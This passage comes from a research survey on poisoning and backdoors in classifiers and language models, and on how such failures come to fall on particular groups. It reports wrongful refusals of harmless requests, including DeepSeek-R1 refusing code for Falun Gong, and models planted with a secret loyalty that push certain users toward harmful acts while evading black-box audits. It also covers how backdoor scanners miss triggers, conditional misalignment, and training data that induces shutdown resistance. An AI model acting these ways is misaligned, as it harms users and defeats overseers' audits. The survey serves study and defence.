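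According to the theorem, an attack of at most $n/k$ examples on any such dataset leaves every locally dependent learner with less than a 50% chance of returning the classifier it would have learned from clean data. With 25,000 examples in 100 groups, 250 poisoned examples are enough. More varied data has more groups, so the attacker can poison a smaller share of the examples.

Real neural networks are only partly local. Even at the highest dose, no group's accuracy fell to zero. The theorem also covers only defences that run without human input. A person who collects a varied validation set and annotates it carefully can see the group fail, if the annotations identify that group.

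The defences they tested mostly look for training examples that don't fit the rest of the data. One of them, TRIM, trains a model, discards the examples with the highest loss, and repeats. This works while poisoned examples are a minority in the target group. Once they outnumber the clean examples there, the clean ones have the higher loss, so TRIM discards those instead. In a toy dataset with 20 clean points and 30 poisoned ones in the target group, TRIM made the damage worse.

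On the face data, TRIM had an unrealistic advantage because the experimenters gave it the exact number of examples to remove. At the highest dose, it eliminated the 48 points of damage in the worst-hit group, but the damage in another group rose from 24 points to 26. Activation clustering, a defence designed for backdoors, found every poisoned face but discarded a quarter of the training set along with them, and the damage fell only from 22 points to 19. Spectral signatures, another backdoor defence, found 45% of the poisoned faces, and the damage rose to 29 points.

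### Which groups and which models are most vulnerable

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied which properties make a group easy to damage, using simple linear classifiers and stronger attacks than label flipping. They defined a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group, divided by the size of the clean training set. Rose, Suya and Evans found no correlation between a group's size and its vulnerability, according to a later summary in *Fragile Giants* by Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024).

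In artificial two-dimensional data, how easily a group could be attacked depended first on how cleanly the two classes separated. Nearly every group was easy to attack when the classes overlapped heavily, but a group's position made a large difference when they were far apart. The best general predictor was the difference in loss on the clean data between the normal model and a model that misclassifies the group but otherwise fits the clean data as well as it can. If the second model's loss is only slightly higher, the group is easy to attack.

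This predictor also worked on the census data. It may also apply to accidental failures, though Rose and colleagues didn't test this. A small difference in loss means that the training data barely penalizes errors on that group, so an ordinary change in training might be enough to cause them. The retina and genetics models that performed equally well on their standard tests but differently on other patients may be examples.

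Rose and colleagues had less success finding a description that a person could use. Some meaningful traits predicted vulnerability within a selected set of groups, but the pattern didn't generalize. An auditor therefore can't rely on a rule such as checking the smallest minorities first.

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on image and text data and found that models with more parameters were significantly more vulnerable. They attribute this to the long tail of rare cases in most large datasets. A model has to memorize some of these cases to do well on them, and a larger model has more capacity to do so. It can learn a separate rule for a small group, and poisoned examples can corrupt that rule without disturbing the others. They also extend the earlier theorem from the smallest group to any group. Their proof covers only completely local learners, but they expect nearly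 local ones to behave similarly.

Jagielski and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they compared smaller or partly frozen networks with networks whose layers were all trained. These results don't show that a larger model serves minorities worse when its data is clean, because the capacity that lets it learn a wrong rule for a small group also lets it learn a correct rule for that group.

### Language models with a secret loyalty

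More recent experiments plant conditional behaviour in chatbots, where the harm can be bad advice to one kind of user instead of a wrong label. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to have a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency to advance the interests of one person or organisation, the *principal*, in this case a particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user towards harmful acts. It behaved as a normal assistant with everyone else. As in the subpopulation attacks, the condition occurs naturally.

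They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 60,237 artificial conversations. Some conversations showed the disloyal behaviour. Others were near misses, in which the user's views didn't meet the condition or the politician was different, and the model refused. A penalty during training kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original.

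On new conversations that met the condition, the three models showed the behaviour about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was missing and at most 1% of those about another politician. (An AI judge did the counting. It agreed with human labels in 45 of 50 cases and overcounted in the other five, so the true rates are probably a little lower.)

Training on near misses made the behaviour narrow. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them also misbehaved in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and in 19% of those about another politician, mostly politicians who resembled the principal. Ordinary training data contains no near misses designed to narrow a fault, so an accidental failure may well be broader than these planted ones and easier to find by chance.

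Size made no difference to the final rate when all three models were trained on the full set of conversations. The experiment shows that enough data can install the behaviour at any of these sizes. It doesn't show whether a larger model would need less data, so it doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues.

#### What the audits missed

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without looking at their internal workings. They questioned the models directly, tried several ways of prompting them to reveal a hidden aim, and ran an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations. They varied what the auditor knew, from only the fact that models can have hidden objectives to a full description of the loyalty.

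The fixed sets of prompts found nothing in any model when the auditor didn't know the principal, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Each method had only 30 attempts per model and level of knowledge, so by the rule of three a single zero is compatible with a success rate of up to 10%, but every one of these results was zero. When the auditor knew the principal, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts, and many methods still found nothing. The automated agent couldn't reliably tell the trained models from untouched ones until it had the full description. Even then the comparison was unclear, because the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model also produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

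The same models misbehaved about 70% of the time in realistic conversations with the users in question. The audits failed because they rarely recreated those conversations. This is fairly encouraging for ordinary subgroup failures, since a tester can usually obtain requests from a region or profession without guessing at a hidden aim.

#### What checking the training data found

The behaviour was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations into ordinary chat logs at 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total, and models trained on these mixtures still misbehaved in 56% to 65% of the relevant conversations. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was. In the 12.5% mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned, compared with three of five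 in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

These counts are very small. A random sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain about twelve poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is reasonable when one conversation in thirty is poisoned. But 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining, and a random sample of 100 documents from that training data would almost certainly contain none of them.

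The poisoned conversations were also easy to spot because each showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. Slightly careless code with comments in one language would look unremarkable if each file were checked separately. If a failure arises because a language is scarce in the training data, there is no bad example to flag. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attackers might craft data that gets past such a monitor.

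For comparison, the researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to print a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase. That backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples, while the loyalty took about 60,000 to reach 70%. They attributed the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. But the condition that triggered the loyalty was also more complex, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

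### How backdoor scanners work

A scanner tries to tell whether a finished model has a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues, reporting on the TrojAI program, describe two main approaches. *Weight analysis* trains a classifier on the parameters of many models, some clean and some poisoned, and applies it to the model being tested. It's fast, but it works less well on large models and needs a good collection of reference models. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger, and was arguably the program's most successful method.

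For an image classifier, inversion starts with clean pictures and a blank patch. The scanner follows the gradient of the model's output to adjust the patch until the model assigns every picture with the patch to one class, then repeats this for other classes. A class is suspicious if an unusually small patch is enough. Text is harder because a scanner can't gradually change one word into another. PICCOLO, one of the program's tools, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusts those gradually, and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

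The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a scanner ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A team led by Purdue University scored at least 0.90 in all twelve rounds for which the report lists its inversion results. Another team's score fell to 0.61 on one set of image classifiers. In a round on language models, Purdue's scanner BAIT scored 1.00. BAIT looks for the attacker's fixed output instead of the trigger. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the possible start of that output and checks whether the model continues with unusual confidence.

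*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on poisoned language models tending to memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives a model only the formatting symbols that normally come before a user's message, then has it generate text under 510 different settings for choosing words. Poisoned models often reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and places each one before some simple questions. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the question, that make its answer more predictable, and that move the answer away from the usual one. Finally, it tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour.

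Trigger reconstruction detected 36 of 41 models trained to output a fixed sentence when they saw a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The reconstruction needn't be exact, because parts of a trigger often work. In one very small model, a single fragment set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT, which detected between 43% and 92% of the poisoned models across three model families. These results look weaker than those its developers reported, but the two aren't directly comparable because the developers reported AUCs rather than detection rates.

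### What happens when the trigger is a group of people

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested planted triggers, mostly fixed ones, and excluded context-dependent triggers from their study. Readers therefore have to infer from the scanner's design how it would handle a natural group.

It would probably miss most such failures, starting at the recitation step, because a failure caused by too little data about a region leaves no repeated poison for the model to memorize. There may also be no trigger string to find. A user's region can show in place names, spelling, currency, the libraries a company uses and dozens of other details. None of these has to be present, and few are enough to identify the region on their own. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion assumes a consistent and small trigger, and can struggle when a trigger looks like normal data, as the signs of a natural group do.

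Scanners are also built for triggers that work in any prompt. If the fault affects only database code, adding a city's name to a simple general question may have no effect. When the name does affect the answer, the code may become less secure without the model's output becoming more predictable.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues flag insecure code only if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate of vulnerabilities. The assistant in the earlier example writes unsafe code for 27% of one region's requests and 19% of everyone else's. That is a relative increase of 42%, so the scanner would not flag it even if it found the right string. TrojAI's evidence on weaker backdoors is mixed. In question-answering models, whose triggers mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where a full success is 1, the median loss of AUC was less than 0.05. But when the program's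 testers tried four detectors with perfect scores on language models on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

Some tools are designed to ignore natural conditions. Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, reduces false alarms by comparing a reconstructed trigger with the features that normally distinguish two classes. If the two overlap heavily, it classes the trigger as natural and dismisses it. This is sensible when looking for sabotage, and it improved the accuracy of several scanners, but someone looking for a badly served group might want the results it discards.

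Weight analysis has a related difficulty because it needs clean models for comparison. If every model trained on the same public data has the same weakness in one language, the classifier learns to treat that weakness as normal. Reese and colleagues state that natural trojans in language models are generally harder to detect than injected ones, but they examined only injected ones in the accompanying attention experiment.

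Testers can also train a simple classifier, a *probe*, on a model's internal activations. In TrojAI's language models, the best probe for each trojan detected when the trojan was active with a median AUC of 0.993. Training the probe required labelled examples of the active trojan, which a defender facing an unknown code phrase doesn't have. With a natural group, a tester could collect examples by sending the model requests from that group and grading the answers, but the grading would already reveal the failure.

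## Experiments in which the condition is learned by accident

In the poisoning experiments, somebody chose a group and corrupted the training data to harm it. Ordinary training can also tie a behaviour to a condition without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model to predict the responses in its data, so any feature of the prompt that helps with the prediction can become a cue, even one unrelated to the task.

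Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, has a harmless habit: it tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced this to more than 100,000 training examples. When a problem in the data had parts numbered "1." and "2.", the response contained the phrase 93% of the time. They then trained models on mixtures of these examples with and without the phrase. How often the models used the phrase depended on the mixture, and they never used it when the data didn't contain it.

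*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes such links to how people put datasets together. A curator's purpose determines both the task in the examples and incidental features, such as the assistant's persona. The two then occur together in every example, so nothing in the dataset shows which of them a learned behaviour should depend on.

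### Misalignment that returns with a cue

The stakes are higher when the behaviour is harmful. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained only to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Developers have several remedies, which seem to work on the usual test questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the remedies often leave a model conditionally misaligned, meaning that it behaves harmfully only on inputs resembling part of its training data.

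#### Poisoned fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues had an AI model write recipes for fish and seafood dishes that each contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod. They mixed these with safe recipes for dishes without fish, so that 10%, 20% or 30% of the 6,000 recipes were poisonous. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures, then asked the models eight open questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea.

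GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the model scored as well as the original GPT-4o, so a developer who ran only standard checks would have found nothing wrong.

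These three questions were selected from the eight, and with 100 answers per question, 1.4% is only one or two answers. The pattern was also less clear in GPT-4.1. Even the 10% mixture made it give misaligned answers to several of the ordinary questions, and larger shares of poisoned data made this worse.

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, 17.8% of questions with a marine cue and 25.3% of questions that followed a sentence about cooking. The simplest account of cue learning doesn't predict that the cooking cue would be stronger, because most of the cooking examples in the data were safe and only the fish dishes were poisonous. The model may have linked the misbehaviour to the recipe dataset as a whole. If so, a tester who knew exactly which recipes were poisonous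 would still have tried the weaker marine cue.

#### Insecure code among ordinary conversations

The effects were much larger when the bad data was insecure code and the good data was ordinary helpful chat. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with 20% insecure code, and to 25.0% and 43.3% with 90%. Models trained on as little as 5% insecure code showed some misalignment.

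These averages hide differences between questions. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of the key mixtures, and the differences were unlikely to be due to chance. Cutting the share of bad data therefore doesn't make a model safer on every question.

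Training on good data afterwards reduced misalignment far more than mixing it in. A GPT-4o model that had first learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions after training on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. With the Python instruction, the rate was 0.41%, or roughly ten of 2,400 answers, mostly to two of the eight questions. An untouched GPT-4o gave none, so some misalignment remained, but the rate was about a fiftieth of the 20% mixture's. The same pattern appeared with different helpful data and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

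#### Making the bad behaviour look acceptable

Another remedy leaves the bad answers in the training data but changes the prompts so that the answers seem reasonable. In one version, the user says they need the insecure code for teaching. Earlier work had found no broad misalignment after this kind of training. Dubiński and colleagues found almost none in GPT-4.1 on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%.

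A related method, *inoculation prompting*, adds one fixed instruction to every bad training example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when the model is in use. This is meant to make the model connect the behaviour with the instruction rather than with its normal role. But GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code also gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as an instruction to be as truth-seeking as possible. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

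The cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment the training data contained 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, and the inoculation instruction was to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. When tested without an instruction, most of the resulting models almost never named themselves as Hitler. They nearly always did with the original instruction, and often did even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. Part of that effect is unrelated to inoculation, since the same words raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without it. With a different inoculation instruction, only cues that closely matched it in meaning still triggered the behavior.

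Similar wording is an unreliable guide to which prompts will work as cues. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the strongest cues produce internal activations close to those of the training instruction, and that this closeness predicts a cue's strength better than similarity of wording does. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives more direct evidence that internal representations matter. It measures how fine-tuning shifts a model's representation of its training prompts, then applies the same shift to the original model's representations of unrelated questions. This produced significantly more misaligned answers than a random shift.

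Remedies that change the training prompts are also harder to test. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven inoculation setups and warns that changing the training prompts makes them less like the test prompts. Bad behaviour may then become rarer in the test only because the test prompts lack a cue that was present in training.

#### What reduced the effect

Dubiński and colleagues found two changes that reduced misalignment when a model learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The first was to train the model on wrong answers it had written itself. Under the exact inoculation instruction, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers were then misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers, and the related instructions had no effect. The same change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. The second was to include the written reasoning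 behind each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% without it. The rate had been 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment that didn't use a reasoning model's answers.

Mai and Kaczér studied the correlation itself by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about security, law or medicine, mixed with one ordinary request with a good answer for every five examples of bad advice. At most 5.6% of the models' answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Adding one sentence about the user's situation, such as a remark about changing admin passwords, raised the rate to 18.9% in the security model, 41.9% in the legal one and 58.2% in the medical one. A matching sentence about tidying recipe cards and spice jars had much less effect.

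In the added data, good answers never followed a description of that kind of situation. Mai and Kaczér therefore took opening sentences from the fine-tuning prompts, attached them to copies of half the ordinary requests, and kept the good answers. The total amount of data stayed the same. The rates fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%. Copies without the extra sentence didn't help, while copies with sentences from everyday chat gave about three-quarters of the improvement. So a developer who doesn't know what the bad data is about can still remove much of the effect. In the medical model, most of the remaining bad answers followed three sentences about a health problem the user was trying to treat, and the model often gave bad advice about that problem instead of answering the question.

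Dubiński and colleagues call their fine-tuning a small-scale, toy setting. They did not test reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and is a large part of how developers build current systems. They argue that the three remedies are nonetheless common in practice, and they cite an Anthropic experiment with a more realistic pipeline. In that experiment, safety training removed misbehaviour from chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The size of the effect also depends on the model, since Mai and Kaczér could not reproduce the insecure-code result on Qwen2.5-7B. All of these experiments began with deliberately harmful data, so they show how a model can learn to link bad behaviour to a cue, but they don't measure how often real training sets contain harmful examples.

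### Searching commercial models for learned cues

Murray and colleagues looked for accidental cues in finished chatbots. After general training, a chatbot goes through *post-training* on many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Each chunk has quirks of wording and format, and Murray and colleagues use the term *chunky post-training* for when a chatbot learns these quirks. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said the sum was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle.

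#### How the search works

Murray and colleagues' search tool, SURF, needs no access to a model beyond sending it prompts. A tester starts by writing a rubric that describes a failure, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right. SURF also needs a set of *attributes*, which are short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". The researchers had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data.

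In the first round, SURF draws up to five attributes at random for each of about 360 new prompts. One language model writes a prompt that fits all the chosen attributes, and the model under test answers it. A judge, also a language model, scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric. A score above 70 is meant to be an unmistakable failure. The highest-scoring prompts go into a store called the *replay buffer*, along with their answers, scores and attributes.

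Before the next round, each attribute $a$ gets the weight

$$w(a)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}} s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the buffer, $s_j$ is the score of stored prompt $j$, and $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it. An attribute that occurs in three stored prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 gets a weight of 240. One that occurs in a single prompt with a score of 60 gets 60, so SURF will draw it a quarter as often. The new prompts then compete with the old ones for places in the buffer.

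The scores usually level off after 5 to 15 rounds. Searches tend to settle on different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel and pooled the best results. Unlike methods that look for failing groups in labelled data, SURF writes its own prompts, so it can find failures that no existing test set covers. But it can only combine attributes already in its stock.

#### What it found

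The table gives the percentage of 75 final search results in which each model wrote unwanted code, analysed a problem while ignoring the user's other needs (such as distress), added needless maths, wrongly contradicted the user, or refused a harmless request.

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
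| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF found at least 75 prompts that led to a wrongful refusal, not that the model refuses every harmless request. With the typical settings, even a short search of five rounds generates 27,000 prompts, and the percentages describe only 75 of the highest-scoring ones. They don't measure how often real users write such prompts. Each model also faced different prompts, because the search adapts to the model's answers, so a model with a higher percentage could fail less often in use. The low percentage for Opus 4.5 could mean that it refuses few harmless requests or that the search didn't find the ones it refuses.

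To check that these failures weren't one-off accidents, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each one 20 times, and collected 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. This is good evidence that the models have stable weaknesses near those prompts. Even so, a small change in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Haiku 4.5 denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 tries when the question began with "Is", and in none when it began with "Isn't".

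Most of the tests ran the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, failures became much rarer and harder to reproduce, though they didn't disappear. The same model may therefore fail more often for customers of a small company that uses it without a system prompt than for people who use Anthropic's own app.

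### Tracing a failure to its training data

Because Ai2 released all of Tülu 3's training data, Murray and colleagues could look for the causes of the model's failures. SURF had found that the model sometimes answered with unwanted code when a prompt used elaborate words. They investigated this with TURF, a companion tool that searches the examples used for *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.

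Before any search, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training response, and the tool groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. To explain a failure, one judge lists ten features of the bad response without seeing the rubric, so it can't just restate the complaint. A second judge sees the rubric and picks the features most responsible for the failure. In this case, the main feature was the response's extensive code examples.

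TURF then finds the 1,000 response attributes in the training data that are closest to this feature and counts which clusters occur in the matching prompts. Formal, elaborate vocabulary scored 831 out of 1,000. For example, the word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The dataset was presumably meant to teach coding, but it also taught the model to treat "elucidate" as a request for code.

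The count isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in general, so a feature found in most prompts could score highly without causing anything. Retraining gives stronger evidence. One of Tülu 3's training datasets teaches it to reject false premises, and about 250 of the examples ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also denied true inventions, such as Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about true inventions, the models made fewer wrong denials and still rejected more than 90% of the false inventions.

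Such cues can lower test scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which mostly call for one-word answers. The model's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, barely changed. When they added mathematical typesetting commands to ordinary maths problems, Tülu 3 relied more on a software tool it didn't have, made up the tool's output, and got more answers wrong.

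TURF searches only the fine-tuning data. Learned cues sometimes grew stronger and sometimes weaker in Tülu 3's later training stages, and Murray and colleagues found no way to predict which. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) covers one such later stage in OLMo 2, another open model. It uses the model's internal activations to trace several unwanted behaviours to the preference data, in which each example marks one of two answers as better.

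Developers can't rely on reading the data to spot such problems. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause unrelated bad behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers read a selection of 64 of them and tried to pick out a behaviour that the data caused, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues built the datasets to be hard to predict, so side effects of typical data may be easier to foresee. But they also cite a real case in which training data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after the model's release.

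### Scanning normally trained models

Tao and colleagues looked for triggers that nobody had planted, mostly in image and text classifiers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, did the same for models that work with computer code. They searched five models that nobody was known to have poisoned for a variable or function name that would change the output when inserted into a program. They ran this search for 44 combinations of model, task and goal.

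They found some effect in nearly all the combinations, but its size varied widely. In UniXcoder, which they had trained to detect security flaws, the most effective names reversed 62% of the verdicts in one direction and 74% in the other. In CodeT5, the figures were 3% and 10%. In models that summarise or repair code, most figures were below 10%. Deliberately planted triggers worked nearly every time in the flaw detectors.

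Most of these conditions are artificial. One name that fooled a flaw detector was `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, which no programmer is likely to type, and the word "Choice" doesn't occur anywhere in that model's training and test data. Others are more ordinary. In a code search engine, renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place in the results to second, and `filename` occurs in 3.7% of the Python examples the researchers used.

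Chen and colleagues found that the strongest triggers contained words that occurred unusually often with the target output in the training data. Removing such a word weakened a trigger much more than removing any other word. But the words most skewed toward the target output had little more effect on their own than random ones, so simply counting suspicious words wouldn't have revealed the weaknesses. Changing seven training settings, such as the learning rate, made almost no difference, although they tested this on only one model and one task. Tao and colleagues thought that a model's architecture and training method also played some part.

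Both teams could remove weaknesses after finding them. In Chen and colleagues' study, further training against the known triggers cut their average success rate in UniXcoder from 68% to 1%. Defences that don't start from a known trigger gave inconsistent results and sometimes made the models easier to fool. The largest model Chen and colleagues scanned directly has only 1.3 billion parameters. They also tried a few triggers on the much larger GPT-3.5, where one worked 12% of the time and two failed.

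### From wording to groups of people

Most of the cues in this research are words, topics and formats, and people's use of these varies with their language, schooling and job. A model can therefore serve one group worse without any information about who belongs to it. Suppose that a cue raises the failure rate by $d$ wherever it occurs, and that it occurs in a share $q_1$ of one group's requests and $q_0$ of everyone else's. If nothing else differs, the gap between the groups is

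$$(q_1-q_0)\,d.$$

Suppose a model fails on 14% of requests with the cue and 4% of requests without it. If 30% of the group's requests contain the cue, compared with 10% of everyone else's, the model fails on 7% of the group's requests and 5% of everyone else's. The cue raises the failure rate by ten points, but the gap between groups is only two points. By the formula given earlier, a tester would need about 2,200 prompts per group to detect that gap reliably.

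The experiments measure something like $d$, often for prompts that the researchers chose because they worked, and none measures $q_1$ or $q_0$. Elaborate English may be more common among lawyers or people who learned the language from textbooks, but Murray and colleagues had no data on who writes that way. A group's requests may also contain several cues at once, some of which lower the failure rate. These studies make group failures plausible, but they can't show which groups are affected or by how much.

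The evidence is more direct when the cue is a fact about the user. Dubiński and colleagues found that saying the user was a professional Python programmer increased misalignment in models trained partly on insecure code, though less than code templates did. In a model trained partly on bad security advice, asking it to explain things as if to a complete beginner had a similar effect. But the researchers had supplied the bad data in both cases and chosen cues that resembled it. A real product would show the same pattern if, for example, the worst advice in its training data mostly answered beginners' questions. Nobody in these studies checked whether real training data is like this.

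The closest thing to a subgroup failure learned from ordinary data is Tülu 3's tendency to give shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. Asked in English how many planets there are, it named all eight and added a note about Pluto, but in Malay it gave only the number. Because the language triggers the shorter answers, they go almost entirely to people who use Malay or Indonesian. Murray and colleagues found the tendency in versions of the model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and it persisted through the later stages of training. The harm here is slight, but a short answer to a medical or legal question could leave out something important.

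A failure that depends on wording also needs a different test from one that depends on identity. Adding "I live in Malaysia" to a request in standard English tests how the model responds to the stated country, but not how it responds to the way people there write.

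## Audits that change the setting: code security and political context

In a *paired-prompt audit*, the tester sends the same request many times and changes only one detail about the user or the setting, for example by adding "I live in Malaysia." If the detail is irrelevant to the task, the right answer stays the same, so any systematic difference in quality is a defect, whatever caused it.

With $T$ tasks, let $r_{t,c}$ be the share of bad outputs on task $t$ when the prompt mentions context $c$, and $r_{t,0}$ the share when it doesn't. The audit estimates

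$$\Delta_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{t,c}-r_{t,0}\right).$$

The tester compares versions of the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. A model's output is partly random, so the tester has to run every version several times.

Auditors have to judge which details of the setting should not affect the response. A request that mentions a hospital might reasonably get stricter access controls than one that doesn't. But hardly any setting justifies a database query that outsiders can tamper with, so code security is a good subject for this kind of audit.

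### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known example is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike is a US security vendor, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results about AI coding tools. It tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model released in January 2025. It ran the raw open model so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

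The testers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and they added phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Tibet". They ran each task five times in each of 121 settings, including one with nothing added, for a total of 30,250 outputs per model.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable when the prompt had no added context, and 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the relative increase is 43%. The company also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

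In one example, R1 wrote sound payment code when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code and wrote invalid PHP. In a follow-up with a more complex prompt, R1 built a working website for Uyghurs, but anyone could access its administration panel. Every repetition of this test produced severe flaws, while CrowdStrike found milder ones when it asked for a football fan club's website. The website prompts differed in several details, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

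R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but its final answer was a one-line apology. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from the model itself. They are also a disparity, although users can see them.

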